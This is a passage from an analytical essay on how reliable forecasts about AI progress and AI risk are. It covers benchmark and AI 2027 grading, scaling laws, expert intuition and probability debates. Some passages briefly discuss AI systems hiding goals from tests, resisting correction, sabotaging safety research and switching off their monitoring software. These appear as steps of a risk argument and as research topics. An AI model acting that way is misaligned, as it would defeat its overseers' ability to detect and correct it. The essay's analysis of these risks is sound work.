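Under the question's rules, a solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, recognizes it, at least two years after publication. The September 2026 solution therefore can't count before late 2028. Someone who was certain in 2025 that AI would solve the problem within a year should still have answered close to zero for 2027. The panel's 10 percent will earn a good Brier score of 0.01 for that date, even though OpenAI published its solution well before then.

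Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel's research, noticed the rule and gave 2 percent for 2027. He gave 40 percent for 2030, twice the panel's median. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced his forecast most. Hassabis said his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, and Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. Other panelists with high forecasts often cited the same statement, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed what companies say.

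In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute said AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the problems. Hassabis was much closer to the truth, although OpenAI published the solution. The panelists who believed Hassabis didn't need much insight into mathematics, but they had to judge correctly that someone with access to unreleased research was worth believing on this question.

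### AI 2027 and the company leaders

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI could go from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario's predictions for 2025. They put the overall pace at about 65 percent of the scenario's, which means that a year of the scenario's progress would take about 18 months.

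The scenario predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's annualized revenue, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion. Its overall grade rises from 65 to 75 percent if one averages over individual predictions instead of categories.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the scenario's grade to between 70 and 90 percent. The new grade no longer counts some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, so faster progress may not explain all of the improvement. Outside AI capability, the update marks as wrong the scenario's prediction that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026. The scenario's largest error on any measure was overestimating how much the public would worry about AI.

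Even these forecasters were soon surprised by fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. They acknowledge that less than three months before, their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4 percent chance. The size of the error is uncertain, because METR estimated the total speed-up at about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

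Some well-known people have predicted progress that was plainly too fast. By August, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 12 predictions it tracks and counted four as misses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to write 90 percent of code by 2025, Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce. The fourth miss was computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's older prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The only correct prediction was the Olympiad gold medal. The site is anonymous and picks the "loudest" predictions, so its 20 percent success rate doesn't describe executives' forecasts in general.

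One official forecast can soon be checked. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes the forecast more precise and gives reasons for doubting it.

Todd rates company leaders' forecasts more favorably than the ledger does. He finds the leaders only slightly too optimistic and suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. The two assessments can both be right, because a count of hits and misses ignores the size of each error. If an event happens in September, a leader's forecast of July that year and a survey forecast of 2054 both count as misses, but the leader's forecast would have been much more useful for planning.

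### Why some groups did better

According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most over the 18 months to October 2026, AI experts did somewhat better, and company executives came closest. But the groups did not all answer the same questions. Panelists gave numbers for every question the institute asked, while executives chose what to predict and seldom gave probabilities. Executives can also help their predictions come true, since they decide what their companies work on.

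Habitual optimism could explain much of the ranking. People who always expect fast technological change will look skilled when AI speeds up, just as the domain experts in the 2022 tournament looked better on AI and worse on climate. But even within AI, optimism did not reliably help. On the four tests in the 2025 survey that give percentage scores, the median forecasts were wrong by about 10 points on average. Adding 10 points to all four would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld, worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, and left the average error almost unchanged.

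In the same survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 predicted about as well as people who expected it later. A person can expect AI to score high on tests and still think the scores mean little for the rest of the economy, so good short-run forecasts don't show who is right about the long run.

Company leaders also see unreleased models and the results of unfinished research. Hassabis's statement suggests that this access can matter a great deal, but it probably helps most in predicting what a laboratory is about to achieve. It helps much less in predicting how quickly other businesses will use AI, which may be why Altman's prediction about agents in the workforce was too early.

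There is also some evidence of skill, at least in learning from mistakes. Machine learning researchers became better calibrated between Steinhardt's contests, and Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected his two errors at the end of 2025. Superforecasters may be adjusting too. In spring 2026, their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' date. A slowdown in AI progress would test skill better than another fast year, because it would distinguish skilled forecasters, who should lower their predictions in time, from habitual optimists.

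## Which judgments about AI meet the conditions

Most scored forecasts about AI cover the next year or two, but the largest disagreements are about what happens later. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to particular tasks, so some of a person's judgments about AI may deserve much more trust than others. The table applies the earlier checklist to six such judgments. The case counts are rough estimates for one experienced person.

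| Judgment | Cues | Comparable cases seen | Wait for feedback | Clarity of feedback | Can the forecast change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss of a larger model | Losses of smaller models trained in the same way | Hundreds of small training runs, a few large ones | Hours to months | Very clear | Slightly, since a poor forecast may stop the run |
| Result of next week's experiment | The task, the design and earlier results | Hundreds | Days | Fairly clear, though chance can mislead | Slightly, since it affects which experiments people run |
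| Benchmark score in a year | Past scores and planned spending on computing | Dozens, but from only a few separate years | A year | A clear number, but people dispute its meaning | Somewhat, since developers work on the tests people watch |
| Economic effects in five years | Businesses' use of AI so far, earlier technologies | One at most | Five years | Poor, since much else affects the economy | Yes, through investment, hiring and laws |
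| Date when AI surpasses people at all work | Trends in abilities and computing | None | Perhaps decades | Poor, since people define the milestone differently | Yes, through investment and regulation |
| Whether advanced AI escapes human control | Behavior of today's models, theoretical arguments | None | Unknown | A disaster would be clear, but its absence proves little | Yes, since a warning can lead to prevention |

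### Training loss

The strongest regularity in AI concerns how well language models predict text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a huge body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 50 percent gives 0.69, and 10 percent gives 2.30. The loss for a whole text is the average of these values.

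A scaling law is a formula that links the loss to the size of the model, the amount of data or the amount of computing. The simplest version is L = (*Nc*/*N*)^α, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Researchers estimate the constants *Nc* and α from models already trained. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, as long as data and computing don't run short. A model with a loss of 3.00 would reach 2.85 after one doubling and about 1.80 after ten, when it would have 1,024 times as many parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a floor below which the loss can't fall, and treats the law as a description of particular experiments rather than a universal theorem.

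Few environments in AI have such high validity, but researchers have misjudged even this one. The 2020 paper concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), developers who followed the earlier advice trained their models on too little data.

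Lourie and colleagues also show how easily people can miss the regularity. They trained small models with many combinations of settings, such as how far each training step changes the model. They saw no scaling law with four combinations per model size, couldn't estimate it reliably with 16, could see it but only imprecisely with 64, and estimated it accurately with 256. A researcher who tried only a handful of settings would get quick, exact results and still not see the pattern, because fast feedback helps only if the person sees enough of the right cases.

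A scaling law also doesn't predict when models will improve. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's published figures for its own models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The law can hold through such a change, because a company can add computing faster or find better training methods. But someone who used the old annual rate to predict later progress would have been badly wrong.

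Even forecasts of loss could start to change the outcomes they predict. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes loss as a basis for shared safety standards among AI companies. The companies would agree on limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A scaling law might then correctly predict a loss that no company reaches.

### From loss to abilities

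A predictable loss doesn't make a model's abilities predictable, partly because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) describes models learning common patterns first and rarer, more sophisticated ones later. The overall loss curve looks smooth even though the model learns individual patterns in steps, and a forecaster can't tell from the average which patterns come next.

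Abilities can also jump when a task needs many correct steps. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete 12 percent of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete 67 percent.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), however, reports that accuracy often follows a simple formula under controlled conditions. There is also evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss. If so, a researcher could predict that two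 such models will be equally capable without knowing what either will be able to do.

Training after pretraining adds more uncertainty. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be straight after pretraining, but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that the abilities of downloadable reasoning models with the same loss rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading companies' unpublished models. If it does, someone who forecast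 the loss perfectly could still miss about half of the progress.

### Experiments, benchmarks and the economy

Predicting next week's experiment offers the best opportunity to learn, because a researcher can make hundreds of predictions and see each result within days. The cues also seem to have some validity. Jaffe and Sherburn gave language models the task, the description and the earlier scores for 1,173 experiments, and newer models predicted the results with smaller errors than older ones.

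Yet the evidence that experts can judge AI ideas well is weak. They chose the better of two ideas only 48.9 percent of the time. One possible reason is that researchers, like employers, get feedback only on the cases they select. They run the experiments they find promising and never learn whether the others would have worked.

Forecasters can check their benchmark predictions against clear results, but one strong new model can raise many scores at once, so they get fewer separate lessons than there are benchmarks. The trend they rely on can also change. It sped up when reasoning models arrived, and forecasters used to the slower pace were likely to underestimate later scores.

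Tests also become less useful as models improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that on MMLU, a set of exam questions, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. Human experts score around 90 percent. Leading models then clustered in the high 80s, and the test could no longer be used to distinguish them, so anyone who had learned the patterns in its scores had to start again on a new test.

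The available cues about AI's economic effects over five years conflict. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. Feedback may also fail to show which forecast was right. If productivity stays flat, one forecaster can conclude that AI has little economic effect, while another can say that businesses are still making the investments that come before a boom.

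Nobody has seen machines surpass people at every kind of work. Armstrong and Sotala compared forecasts of when this will happen with Shanteau's ten task characteristics and found that only one was clearly favorable, namely that people expect errors.

Long-run forecasts can also help to make themselves true. Moore's law began as an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips, then became a schedule for the industry. Gordon Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling. Forecasts that AI will soon match people may similarly attract money and talent that bring the date forward. The forecaster would then be right partly because the forecast helped cause the outcome, as with the physician who spread typhoid.

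### How confidence could spread from one task to another

An AI researcher may be skilled at judging a training run but have no tested skill at predicting the future of AI. Kahneman and Klein describe the same uneven skill in finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, whose confidence comes mostly from their short-term judgments.

AI research could easily have the same effect. A researcher who repairs a faulty training run may see the loss fall within an hour. After years of such successes, the researcher justifiably feels that they understand how these systems work. Whether AI will surpass people by 2040 is a question about the same systems and uses much of the same vocabulary, so an answer may come to mind with the same feeling of understanding. If the answer is wrong, the researcher won't find out for years.

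There is good evidence that people don't learn the answers to long-run questions about AI from everyday work on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that people who have similar training, work in the same organizations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Researchers' survey answers also moved by decades when the wording of the questions changed.

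The evidence that confidence carries over is less direct. It comes mainly from other professions, and many AI researchers admit that they are unsure about the future. One could test the idea by asking researchers for both short-run and long-run forecasts. The idea would gain support if success on the short-run questions made them more certain about the distant future without making them agree more.

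This argument applies equally to optimists and pessimists. A researcher who spends all week watching models make silly mistakes may feel certain that they will never be dangerous, but has had no more feedback on that question than a colleague who is certain of disaster.

### Disasters that happen once

People can learn to recognize danger only by repeatedly comparing early signs with what followed. A permanent loss of control over AI would not allow this, because people would have seen only cases in which control held before it happened, and would have no later case in which to apply what they learned from it.

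Safe years provide only weak evidence in the meantime, though ten of them can feel like a great deal of experience. Suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent a year and another puts it at 5 percent. The first expert's estimate implies a 99 percent chance of ten safe years, and the second's implies 60 percent. An observer who initially found the two equally believable should favor the first by only 62 to 38 after ten safe years. If the danger begins only once AI reaches a certain level of ability, safe years before then are even weaker evidence.

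Feedback is more confusing when prevention succeeds. If a warning persuades developers to fix a serious fault, the predicted harm doesn't occur, and the warning may look like a false alarm.

People in other dangerous fields learn from smaller failures. Investigators can study many plane crashes, and pilots can practice for emergencies in simulators that engineers have checked against real aircraft. AI developers can also learn from minor failures of control, but how much they learn about a catastrophe depends on how similar those failures are to it. A weak AI system may cooperate only because it can't resist its operators. Its good behavior would then be misleading evidence about a stronger system, no matter how much of it developers observed.

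Kahneman and Klein mention a comparable problem in firefighting, a skyscraper fire in which the heat shielding around the structural support had unexpected damage. Even experienced firefighters had had no chance to learn how such a building would behave.

### Safety experiments and scored forecasts

Safety researchers can reasonably reply that they no longer have to guess about hypothetical systems. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala wrote that people had only "the haziest impression" of what an artificial intelligence would be like. Researchers can now train a model to misbehave, try a safeguard and see within weeks whether it works.

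Researchers have a real opportunity to learn here, but so far they have not demonstrated much skill. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), researchers often mispredicted the results of six safety experiments, even though the forecasters included whoever was running each one. Wen and colleagues also tested experts on five topics, including alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, but used at most 12 pairs of ideas per topic. These samples are small, and researchers may improve with practice.

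Even perfect predictions about today's models would not show that someone can judge much more capable ones. Evidence of danger probably carries over to stronger models better than evidence of safety does. For example, if a weak model can get around a safeguard, a stronger one probably can too, but a safeguard that holds against the weak model may still fail against the stronger one.

A good record on near-term questions shows that a forecaster can turn evidence into sensible probabilities, which any long-range forecast requires. But a forecaster who is well calibrated on whether a model will score above 90 percent on a test may not be well calibrated on vaguer questions about the distant future. Calibration training, similarly, helped people with some kinds of questions and not others. There is no evidence yet on whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject or superforecasters' skill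 at forecasting matters more for long-range questions about AI.

Scores on near-term forecasts may be more useful for finding theories to distrust. If someone's account of AI progress keeps failing on one-year questions, there is reason to doubt what it implies about the next 20 years.

### Analogies and explicit arguments

Some people may bring useful skill from a related field, such as computer security. But knowing a subject doesn't guarantee success at long-range forecasting. In Tetlock's 25-year study, subject knowledge helped the nuclear experts but not the border experts.

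Choosing the right comparison is also hard. Someone who compares AI to electricity will expect slow change, while someone who thinks of ChatGPT's first two months will expect fast change. If they choose the comparison by feel, their forecasts still rest on untested intuition. A security engineer's experience is more helpful when it suggests something specific that researchers can test, such as whether a model can switch off the software that monitors it.

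The two conditions apply only to the steps in an argument that someone judges by feel. Nobody needs a mathematician's track record to check a proof, for example. Many people would say that their views on AI also rest on arguments rather than intuition, but they can easily overlook any steps that they judged by feel.

Armstrong and Sotala recommend breaking a prediction into parts to expose its hidden assumptions. They discuss the argument that AI will match people once computers match the brain's processing power. Computer speed can be measured, but estimates of the brain's capacity differ by orders of magnitude. The argument also assumes that nobody will need a fundamentally new idea, and its supporters often don't defend that assumption. Armstrong and Sotala think new ideas are much harder to predict than steady work. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that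 had been open for well over a century when they wrote, and there was no good way to estimate when someone would solve it.

Arguments about losing control of AI also contain steps of different kinds. A simple version has four:

1. Companies will build systems that plan better than people do.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that their developers did not intend.
3. Tests will fail to reveal those goals.
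4. The systems will be able to stop people from correcting them.

Experiments on current models provide some evidence about the second and third steps, but people still have to judge how far it applies to future systems. Suppose two people fully accept the first two steps. One gives each of the last two a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps are true, and the other gives each 30 percent. They get probabilities of 81 percent and 9 percent from the same argument. An argument that AI will remain under control can depend on untested judgments in the same way. Writing out the steps at least shows the two people where they disagree, so they can look for evidence about whether tests would reveal a system's goals and whether people could still correct it.

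## How much weight an untested intuition about AI deserves

When nobody can yet test a step in an argument about AI, people often rely on an expert who feels strongly about it. The expert's intuition is evidence only if the expert would be more likely to have it when it is right than when it is wrong. For a warning, the likelihood ratio is the probability that the expert would say "danger" in a dangerous case, divided by the probability that they would say it in a safe one. Multiplying the earlier odds of danger by this ratio gives the odds after the warning.

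Suppose a skilled judge says "danger" in 90 percent of dangerous cases and 10 percent of safe ones, a ratio of 9. A listener who thought the chance of danger was 10 percent (odds of 1 to 9) should raise it to 50 percent (even odds) after hearing the warning. If an unskilled judge says "danger" in half of the dangerous cases and half of the safe ones, the ratio is 1, and the listener's estimate should stay at 10 percent.

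With an untested judge, the listener doesn't know which kind they are hearing. If there is a 20 percent chance that the judge is skilled, the judge will say "danger" in 58 percent of dangerous cases (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) and 42 percent of safe ones (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5). The ratio is 0.58/0.42, or about 1.4, and the chance of danger rises only from 10 to about 13 percent. The same discount applies to reassurance:

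| Chance that the judge is skilled | Chance of danger after hearing "danger" | Chance of danger after hearing "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 13% | 7% |
| 50% | 21% | 5% |
| 100% | 50% | 1% |

A judge's certainty shouldn't change these figures much, since confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. The judge's usual opinion matters more. If the unskilled judge says "danger" in 90 percent of cases, a warning raises the chance of danger only to 12 percent, but a reassurance lowers it to 4 percent.

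A listener who discounts the expert stays close to the probability they started with, known as the prior, so they need to defend that prior too. The same warning from the untested judge would move one listener from 1 percent to 1.4 percent and another from 50 percent to 58 percent. The 20 percent chance that the judge is skilled is also a judgment. Kahneman and Klein would base it on the environment and the expert's history of learning it, and for long-run questions about AI, these give little reason to go higher.

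### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can justify an estimate of existential risk from AI well enough for governments to act on it. They consider three ways a forecaster might convince a skeptic. The first is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to human extinction from AI has happened. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk, but that this estimate would reflect today's technology rather than the future systems people worry about.

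The second way is to use a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from huge asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size. No comparable theory covers AI. The third is to point to a good forecasting record, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting other events carries over to something so different. Few people would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year.

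The estimates also vary widely. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. The median was 3 percent for AI experts and 0.38 percent for superforecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scores can't reveal a habit of exaggerating rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, it would take on the order of a trillion questions before the first forecaster could be expected to have the better Brier score.

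This is a weakness of overall scores, but a test focused on rare events would need far fewer questions. A researcher could look only at events to which a forecaster gave a 1 percent chance. If there were 1,000 such events, all unrelated, about ten should have happened. If none did, the forecaster clearly set the chances too high. Such a test would still be little evidence of how well the forecaster judges AI, because someone can be well calibrated on a thousand ordinary rare events and badly wrong about an unprecedented one.

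Their case also rests on the view that a state should be able to justify its policies to the public, especially burdensome ones such as restricting the release of AI models that anyone can download. They don't object to researchers or companies using these forecasts.

Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unprecedented events can be useful for policy. Hickman, who works at Metaculus, points out that stated probabilities let us track who is consistently accurate about AI progress. This is a good reason to record forecasts of progress, but a weaker reason to record forecasts of extinction, because no one could score those if extinction happened.

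Another reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. Judged by average cost, it is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 1 percent, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower. The argument is correct, but it doesn't make the implied number any better informed than a stated one. It helps in practice because the government only has to decide whether the risk is above 1 percent. Even that can be hard, since the median superforecaster's and the median AI expert's estimates were on opposite sides of 1 percent.

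Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to limit freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests reporting ignorance separately instead of hiding it in one probability. For example, a die might have a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. One side in six, or 17 percent, is known to have a star, and Lohn calls this figure belief. Four sides in six, or 67 percent, could have a star, and he calls this figure plausibility.

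Lohn treats an unreliable expert in the same way. Suppose an expert is 20 percent certain of catastrophe and 80 percent certain that there won't be one. If an analyst considers the expert 30 percent reliable, the result is 6 percent for catastrophe, 24 percent against it and 70 percent ignorance. Unlike a single number, this shows a policymaker how little evidence there is on either side. But it doesn't tell the policymaker whether to buy the safeguard, and the result depends heavily on the analyst's choices. For two experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe, the combined belief can be anywhere from 3 to 32 percent, depending on how the analyst interprets the rest of their uncertainty and which formula combines their views. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming.

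### Yudkowsky's criticism of timeline models

A forecast can start from a formal model instead of someone's intuition. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI system comparable to a human brain, and when that much would be affordable. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, the report put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

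Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularize concern about AI catastrophe, rejected Cotra's method. He argued that the computing needed to build human-level AI depends on how much researchers know about building it, and that nobody can plot the growth of that knowledge. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted human-level AI for about 2010 by estimating when a supercomputer would match the brain's processing power. A computer with the power he specified arrived in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky thought that Cotra's calculation was based on the wrong quantity and that her wide range of estimates didn't fix this. He also thought her date was too late, because researchers would find methods that needed less computing than the ones she had assumed.

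*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review of the report, finds that Cotra anticipated the AI boom and that most of the assumptions her contemporaries challenged have held up. But it also finds that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, so Yudkowsky seems to have been right about the direction of the error.

This doesn't show that intuition predicts dates better than a model. Yudkowsky refused to name a year. He accepted that people's plans imply probabilities, but said wise people would admit that their probabilities about timing were intuitive and probably not very good. His criticism of Cotra's model applies at least as strongly to someone who just feels that AI will arrive in 2035. The model's advantage was that critics could see its assumptions and say which one they rejected.

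### Using a person's track record

Yudkowsky considers it almost certain that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, will kill everyone, though he is much less confident about when. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argues that people shouldn't give this view more weight than the views of other smart people who have long thought about the subject. He cites Yudkowsky's earlier predictions as evidence. In 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology capable of destroying humanity by 2010. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate, he pictured a few programmers making a breakthrough in a basement with little computing power, whereas recent progress has required enormous amounts of computing and data.

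In the earlier example, false alarms should lower the estimated chance that a judge is skilled. A skilled judge would give false alarms in both of two safe cases only 1 percent of the time, and an unskilled judge 25 percent of the time. After two such errors, the chance of skill falls from 20 percent to about 1 percent. But if the list left out four dangerous cases that the judge had called correctly, the chance should be nearly 10 percent. A selective list can therefore be very misleading, and Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked bad predictions on purpose. He also notes that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the first of them. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either dropped his claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly.

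One commenter replied that people who do original work will have mixed records, and that cautious people look better partly because they make few bold claims. The commenter thought people should rely on Yudkowsky mainly to decide which ideas to take seriously, not for exact probabilities. Garfinkel agreed that thinking originally is different from giving reliable probabilities, but said that people concerned about AI already took the risk seriously and now needed to know whether it was closer to 5 or 99 percent.

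Another commenter showed why the number matters. If AI has a 99.99 percent chance of killing everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic saves humanity's future in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50 percent, it does so in more than half of cases. People therefore have to decide how far to trust the estimate if they are dividing money between the two problems, but not if they are choosing which arguments to read.

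### Feelings that lag behind beliefs

Many people find the arguments for AI risk convincing but don't feel afraid. Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, described this conflict in 2023. He had once thought his lack of fear was an important reason to doubt the arguments. Later he noticed that his feelings were slow to respond even to things he fully expected. A friend had told him that intelligent agents would soon live in computer simulations, and he had agreed. Months later he saw a paper about 25 AI agents in a simulated town, and the idea suddenly felt more real, although the paper contained nothing he had doubted.

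Carlsmith compares this to soldiers who know war is terrible but are still shocked by the trenches. If people would feel calm about a distant danger whether or not it was real, their calm is almost no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio near 1). Likewise, if someone is suddenly alarmed by a demonstration in which an AI system did only what they expected, their alarm is no reason to raise their estimate of the danger.

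He also gives a test of whether someone's beliefs are consistent. The probability they assign today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 1 percent chance should therefore see no more than a 50 percent chance of ever raising that estimate to 2 percent, and no more than a 10 percent chance of ever raising it to 10 percent. Someone who is sure the next few models will frighten them should be more worried now.

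Some increases in worry are still predictable. Suppose a person gives human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by some date and a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe if it does. The total risk is 5 percent today. It will rise to 10 percent if the AI arrives, which is consistent because it will fall to zero if the AI doesn't.

Carlsmith still gives gut feelings some weight. He thinks that people who don't act on what they say they believe should ask why, and that someone who urges others to ignore their gut may be trying to get past a useful defense. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reply to his essay, describes personal drawbacks as well as benefits of coming to feel such beliefs. People can prepare for a danger without feeling it vividly, so they may be able to plan better without those drawbacks.

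### Forecasts that can be checked sooner

Forecasters can improve untested judgments by breaking a long-run question into steps, some of which resolve soon enough to give them feedback. The other steps stay untested, and in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk.

The parts also have to matter to the larger question. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters which events would substantially change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems will do something like freeze the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's people for more than a year.

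Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event and how they would change their minds if it did or didn't happen. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent and gives a warning event a 20 percent chance. If the event would raise their estimate to 30 percent, its absence should lower it to 5 percent, because 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. An event is informative if it is reasonably likely and would change the estimate a lot. On average, the new questions that resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on forecasting sites. Even so, the best of all the new questions had about 6 percent of the maximum possible value.

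Such a tree shows where people disagree and records in advance what they say would change their minds. But the changes they predict are also untested intuitions, and "informative" means only that the forecasters expect to learn something. Eight people is a small sample, and the process took a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. That would test their consistency, though a consistent forecaster can still be wrong.

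### Using other people's judgments

Reciprocal scoring avoids the long wait by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor report that it worked as well as ordinary scoring in tests such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. It depends on two assumptions: that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no better way to guess one another's answers than to look for the truth. Both are doubtful for extinction risk. There may be too little evidence for effort to help, and forecasters can base their guesses on the medians already published from the 2022 tournament. If everyone expects the others to answer 3 percent, a forecaster who believes the risk is 0.1 percent will score better by answering 3 percent too. As in the dispute over the expert panel's questions, readers can mistake a forecast of people's opinions for a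 forecast about AI.

Averaging independent judgments reduces random error, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that it improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament by about one standard deviation. The benefit depends on people making different mistakes. Suppose ten untested judges, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.4, all say "danger". The chance of danger rises from 10 to 74 percent if their skill and errors are unrelated, but only to 13 percent if they are all repeating the same argument, the same as after hearing one of them. AI researchers read many of the same papers and talk to one another, so ten who agree should usually count as far fewer than ten independent judges.

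### Planning for failure

Kahneman and Klein both favor the premortem, which Klein developed. A team describes its plan and then imagines that the plan has ended in disaster. Everyone has two minutes to write down why it failed, then reads out their reasons, starting with the leader. People come up with more criticisms when they are told that failure is certain, and the exercise lets them voice doubts that teams often suppress once they have committed to a plan. An AI company might do this before giving a system access to its own code. A government could do it before restricting AI, and a group opposed to restrictions could do it too.

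A premortem can uncover a problem that nobody had mentioned, but it doesn't show how likely the problem is. It could make the problem seem more likely than it is, since specific stories tend to feel more probable than general ones. Kahneman and Klein explain why the method should help but cite no test of whether teams that use it get better results.

Another approach is to choose policies that make sense across a range of views. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. Better computer security at AI companies could qualify, since it also protects against ordinary theft. The reader who objected to their argument asked that policies also be helpful if the risk is high. Perhaps few measures pass both tests, and those that do may be too weak for a serious danger. A measure with serious drawbacks, such as a long pause in AI development, could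 be right at one level of risk and wrong at another, so people considering it still need some view of how likely the danger is.

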